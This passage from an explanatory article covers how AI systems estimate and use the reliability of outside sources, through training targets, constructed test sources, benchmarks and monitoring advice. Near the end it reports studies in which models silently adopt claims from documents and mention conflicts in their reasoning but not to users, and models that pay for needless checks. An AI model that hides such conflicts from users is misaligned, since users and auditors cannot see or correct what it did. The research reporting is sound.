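Burns and colleagues also tried a target that multiplies the student's and the supervisor's probabilities and rescales the result, which is equivalent to adding their log-odds. The table shows both targets when the supervisor gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and α is 0.75, assuming that both of the student's beliefs round up to 1.

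| Student's belief | Target with the confidence loss | Target from adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Adding log-odds lets the supervisor correct an unsure student. The confidence loss treats a belief of 0.55 like one of 0.90 and pushes the 0.55 up to 0.80.

Even so, the confidence loss did better in early tests than the log-odds version, which improved on ordinary training on two tasks. A likely reason is that the student knew far more than the supervisor, which favours any method that gives more weight to the student. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered on 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

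The same method can entrench the student's mistakes. If the claim in the table is false, the supervisor's 0.2 is close to the truth, but the confidence loss still trains the student towards 0.80. The student's next answer then rounds the same way, which reinforces the mistake. On some tasks the loss helped little or did harm, for example when the student was only slightly stronger than the supervisor, or when larger models did worse even after training on correct answers. The figure of nearly 80% therefore comes from the most favourable combination of models. The researchers also checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they held back the largest model and about half the tasks.

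A developer without the right answers can't easily tell which situation applies. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabelled data can't in general show how useful a supervisor is to a particular student. Usefulness depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student can learn. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when most of the supervisors' error lies in patterns it can't represent and so doesn't learn.

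The proof uses two imaginary worlds with the same inputs, supervisor predictions and trained students, but with the right answers reversed. In one world, a supervisor has an error of 3.25 and a student trained on its labels has an error of 4.25, so the training makes things worse. In the other, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the training helps. Since only the right answers differ, you can't tell which world you are in from any amount of unlabelled data.

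A limited number of right answers can be enough to choose how much weight each supervisor gets. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student's internal representation. With m supervisors, there are at most m − 1 independent differences to estimate, and the expected loss from choosing badly shrinks in proportion to the number of right answers. Their proofs cover squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a simple readout trained on a frozen network. They don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, and all the experiments used artificial data.

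## Testing the whole procedure

Even if every step passes its own check, the whole system can still give worse answers than the model alone. A full test requires sources of known reliability, and the simplest way to get them is to invent them.

### Five constructed sources

The tester needs about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the intended topic, with verified answers that nobody used to set up the system. The tester uses half of them to measure the model's accuracy, which we will assume is 80%. For the other 500, a program writes the answers of five sources and selects which answers will be wrong.

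The sources should have invented names, so that the model has no opinion of them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* uses fictional informants for this reason. It also keeps the claim the same whichever informant makes it, so a difference in trust can't come from the claim.

| Source | Actual reliability | Agreement with the model | Estimate from the agreement formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
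| Poor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better than the model | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Shares the model's errors | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Accurate until one important claim | Almost 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With 500 claims, the formula's standard error is about 0.04 for each source, so an estimate that differs from the value in the last column by more than 0.08 needs an explanation.

The good source is as accurate as the model. If the system's trust in it is about 0.68, the system is treating how often the source agrees with the model as how often the source is right. When the source and the model agree, they are right 94% of the time, so the system also fails if agreement doesn't raise its confidence.

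The poor source guesses, so it should have no effect on the system's answers. Failure here is a drift towards whatever the source says, as happened with the small models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*

The third source is right in 83% of its disagreements with the model. A system that distrusts the source because it disagrees will stay at 80% accuracy, while copying the source would give 95%.

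The fourth source gets 150 questions wrong. The program places 60 of these errors among the 100 questions that the model gets wrong, compared with the 30 expected by chance. This raises the source's agreement with the model to 74%, the same rate as an independent source with 90% reliability. A procedure that relies only on the model's beliefs can't distinguish the two sources, so it will fail this test. The tester learns how much damage the failure does and whether the system's spot checks catch it.

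The test needs many copies of the last source, because one lie gives only one result. Half the copies end with a false claim about something important, such as a maximum dose, and half end with a true claim that the model finds equally surprising. Nothing in the record shows whether the final claim is true. In the earlier example, 20 easy true claims made the model trust a website enough to raise its belief in a false dose to 0.52. This is still below the 0.8 threshold for medical doses, so the system should search further or abstain, whether the dose is true or false. It fails if it adopts the false dose or dismisses the true one without looking it up.

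A tester can also vary a source's reliability gradually. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) used six small language models as advisers, made them increasingly misleading, and plotted running estimates of their reliability against their actual accuracy. The estimates and the accuracy both fell as the misleading information increased. The system received feedback after each estimate, so the result supports judging sources by outcomes more than judging them by a model's internal beliefs.

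If the answers are numbers, the tester can measure how far the system follows a source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* uses this formula:

influence = (final answer − average of the other sources)/(source's answer − average of the other sources)

If the other sources average 60, the source says 80 and the system answers 75, the influence is 0.75.

### The baselines to beat

The procedure takes a lot of work, so it should do better than simpler methods. One is to give every source the same trust, here the average of 0.79. Another is to use raw agreement as trust. A third is to verify a sample of each source's claims and use the share that are true as its trust.

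Suppose the model's confidence in each of its answers is 0.8, so the system should switch to a source's answer only if its trust in that source is above 0.8. The table shows the average accuracy of the final answers across the five sources.

| Basis for trust | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Same trust for every source | 80% |
| Raw agreement | 80% |
| Agreement formula | 85% |
| Actual reliability | 87% |

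With raw agreement, the system never changes an answer, because no source agrees with the model more than 80% of the time. The formula gains on the two most accurate sources but loses ten percentage points on the one that shares the model's errors. Verifying 100 claims from each source would bring the result very close to 87%, but it would take 500 verifications. Trusting every source equally is a stronger baseline when the real sources differ less than these five do.

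The system should also beat the model working alone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a source's value depends on who is using it, so no rule that considers only the source can be the best one for every model. Let g be the model's accuracy alone, c its accuracy after seeing a right answer from the source, and w its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. If those reactions stay the same whatever the source's actual reliability, consulting the source helps only if its reliability is above:

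(g − w)/(c − w)

For a model with g = 80%, c = 96% and w = 40%, the break-even point is 0.71. It would be higher for a model that is more easily misled. A result below 0 or above 1 suggests a problem, because the model then does better after wrong answers than alone, or worse after right answers than alone. The tester should repeat this measurement on subjects where the model is weak.

### What verified answers are worth

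For a source that is right 70% of the time, 100 verified claims give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of 0.046. Comparing a claim with the model's beliefs is easier than verifying it but less informative. The table shows how many comparisons are needed to reach the same precision.

| Model's accuracy | Comparisons equivalent to 100 verified claims |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 2,960 |
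| 70% | About 725 |
| 80% | About 310 |
| 90% | About 170 |

These figures assume we know the model's accuracy exactly. If we estimated the 80% from 100 known answers, we would need about 470 comparisons instead of 310.

Lee and colleagues ask how best to use a fixed number of verified answers when a model can supply unlimited judgments. One can use the answers to rate the source directly, or to measure how often the model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects claims and then rate the source from the model's judgments. If the two error rates are equal, the second method is more precise only when the model is right at least 85% of the time, and that threshold is for a source that is right about half the time. By their formula, the threshold rises to 87% for a 70% reliable source and 93% for a 90% reliable one. None of the seven models they tested met the condition when predicting which of two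 chatbot answers people would prefer, though even GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

The condition is strict because there must be enough verified answers to estimate two error rates. If a single accuracy figure is enough, 100 verified answers and unlimited comparisons with an 80% accurate model give a standard error of 0.027, compared with 0.046 from verifying 100 of the source's own claims.

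But more comparisons can't reveal shared errors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that compare pieces of writing. Their verdicts alone don't show whether a judge favors a piece for its quality or its style, but researchers can test for this bias with a few trusted labels for each judge and task.

We can count how often the source and the model are both wrong by verifying a random sample of the source's claims. If the source is 70% reliable, the model is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 6 of 100 claims. With the fourth constructed source, both would be wrong on about 12, and independent errors would produce that many less than 2% of the time. Even a modest sample can therefore reveal shared errors that thousands of comparisons between the source and the model would miss.

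### Measuring discernment with real news sources

In July 2026, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tested models with real news outlets. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, has three measures.

- *Source discernment* is the rank correlation between how far a model changes its answer and how reliable the source is.
- *Truth discernment* is the rank correlation between how far a model changes its answer and how much closer the source's claim is to the truth than the model's own answer.
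- *Correct defence* is how often a model that starts with the right answer keeps it when a source gives a wrong one.

Suppose a model says that Africa has 50 countries, when the right number is 54. A source that says 53 is 3 closer to the truth than the model's answer, and one that says 40 is 10 further from it. A model with good truth discernment would change its answer more in response to the first source.

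The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as survey results and World Bank statistics. They multiplied the right answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, attributed the result to one of 132 news sites, and asked the model for a new estimate. They ran about 670,000 trials.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
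| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 0.53 |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. When models started with a wrong answer and changed it, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of all trials versus 21.3%). Models handled new claims best on the datasets where their own answers were most accurate, as one would expect if they judge claims by what they know.

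The models saw only a user's report of what a site had said, which might explain their low source discernment. To test this, the researchers told two models that the models themselves had found the claim in a web search, and the results were similar. Asking a model to rate the site first improved source discernment, but it stayed low. Telling a model to reason like a Bayesian also improved source discernment, but made truth discernment worse because the models changed their answers too much.

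The researchers assigned claims to sites regardless of reliability, so a respected newspaper was right no more often than a disreputable one. Source discernment therefore measures whether a model takes a site's reputation into account, and a higher score wouldn't have made its answers more accurate in this experiment. A rank correlation also can't show whether the changes were the right size, and the models tested are no longer current. The same three measures would be more informative with sources constructed so that the reliable ones are right more often.

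### When relying and checking have costs

A system can estimate accurately how far to trust a source and still use that estimate badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) tested this with 324 simulated collaborations. In each, a model made three successive decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, pay to check its work, help it improve or do the job some other way. The prompt gave the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice each time.

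GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

Many of the mistakes were needless checks. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was not to check, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless checks could not have improved a later decision, whatever the result. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would save only 0.046. The models skipped useful checks less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of 42 and Qwen3.8 27B skipped 5.

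Models can also learn about a partner by working with it. In 15 scenarios, the best choice was to rely on one partner alone at first, at a slightly higher cost, to find out whether that partner was any good. Sol did this every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never. In seven scenarios where Sonnet failed to do this, it made the right choice when the same information came from a paid audit. Some models also made the mistake of helping the partner with more room to improve instead of the one whose work mattered more later.

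In 24 scenarios, the researchers also gave the models the exact probability that each partner was reliable. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six but made three new ones. An accurate trust estimate therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision, and it may be safer to let software apply the decision rule. The scenarios included all the rules and costs, which are rarely all available in real work, and each model played each scenario only once.

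### Recording the conflict

A user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model already agreed with the source or gave up its own answer to follow it. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues measured how often models disclose this. In one of their examples, a man has been stabbed in the chest and needs fluid drained from around his heart. The source document argues for draining the space around his lungs instead, and the user asks for help adding that treatment to a hospital's emergency protocol.

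On writing tasks like this one, the models flagged nearly all the documents they rated as scientifically impossible, but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which users are least likely to catch on their own. Raising the stakes barely changed how often the models flagged a conflict.

Models that flagged a conflict usually kept their own answer. The most common failure was silent adoption, where the model followed the document without mentioning any conflict. Sometimes a model, most often Gemini or Qwen, flagged the conflict and followed the document anyway. Gemini and the two open models noted conflicts in their reasoning much more often than in the explanation they gave the user. Models occasionally flagged conflicts with accurate documents, so a test should also measure false alarms.

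An auditor needs a record of conflicts to check whether the system resolved them correctly. A wrong answer could come from a false belief, excessive trust in the source or a bad decision rule, and without a record nobody could tell which to fix. The model's own account is too incomplete to serve as that record. Software can instead compare each closed-book reading with the source's claim and save both, along with the trust estimate, the final answer and any search. It can also add a notice to the answer whenever the reading and the claim conflict, without relying on the model to mention it.

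### What to monitor and when to measure again

With such a record, an operator can track how often each source agrees with the model, how often the system changes its answer, and how often it searches or abstains. Suppose a website's reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.70. Its agreement with an 80% accurate model should fall from 74% to 62%. Chance moves the figure by about 4 percentage points in a batch of 100 claims, so the drop would usually be noticeable. A sudden rise also needs attention, because agreement would increase if there were a leak into the closed-book prompt or if the source started copying the model. The random spot checks for shared errors should continue.

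The model's accuracy needs measuring again when the topic or the kind of source changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how large the differences can be by measuring how much more often Mistral Large accepted right answers than wrong ones when it graded two other models.

| Subject | Gap for Gemma 3's answers | Gap for Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 points | 52 points |
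| Biology | 9 points | 38 points |

In biology, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put Gemma's accuracy 33 percentage points below Qwen's, when it was actually 5 points higher. The true difference was far outside the margin of error. An operator who reuses one website's error rates to judge another could make the same mistake, so it is worth checking a few known answers from each site before using the same rates for both.

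The operator should also measure again after updating the model or changing the prompt, the answer format or the sampling settings. On subjects where the facts change, the operator should measure again at regular intervals even if the system stays the same. After a model update, the operator should run the saved questions through the new model and recalculate every source's rating from the new readings alone, because adding them to the old ratings would mix the errors of two models.
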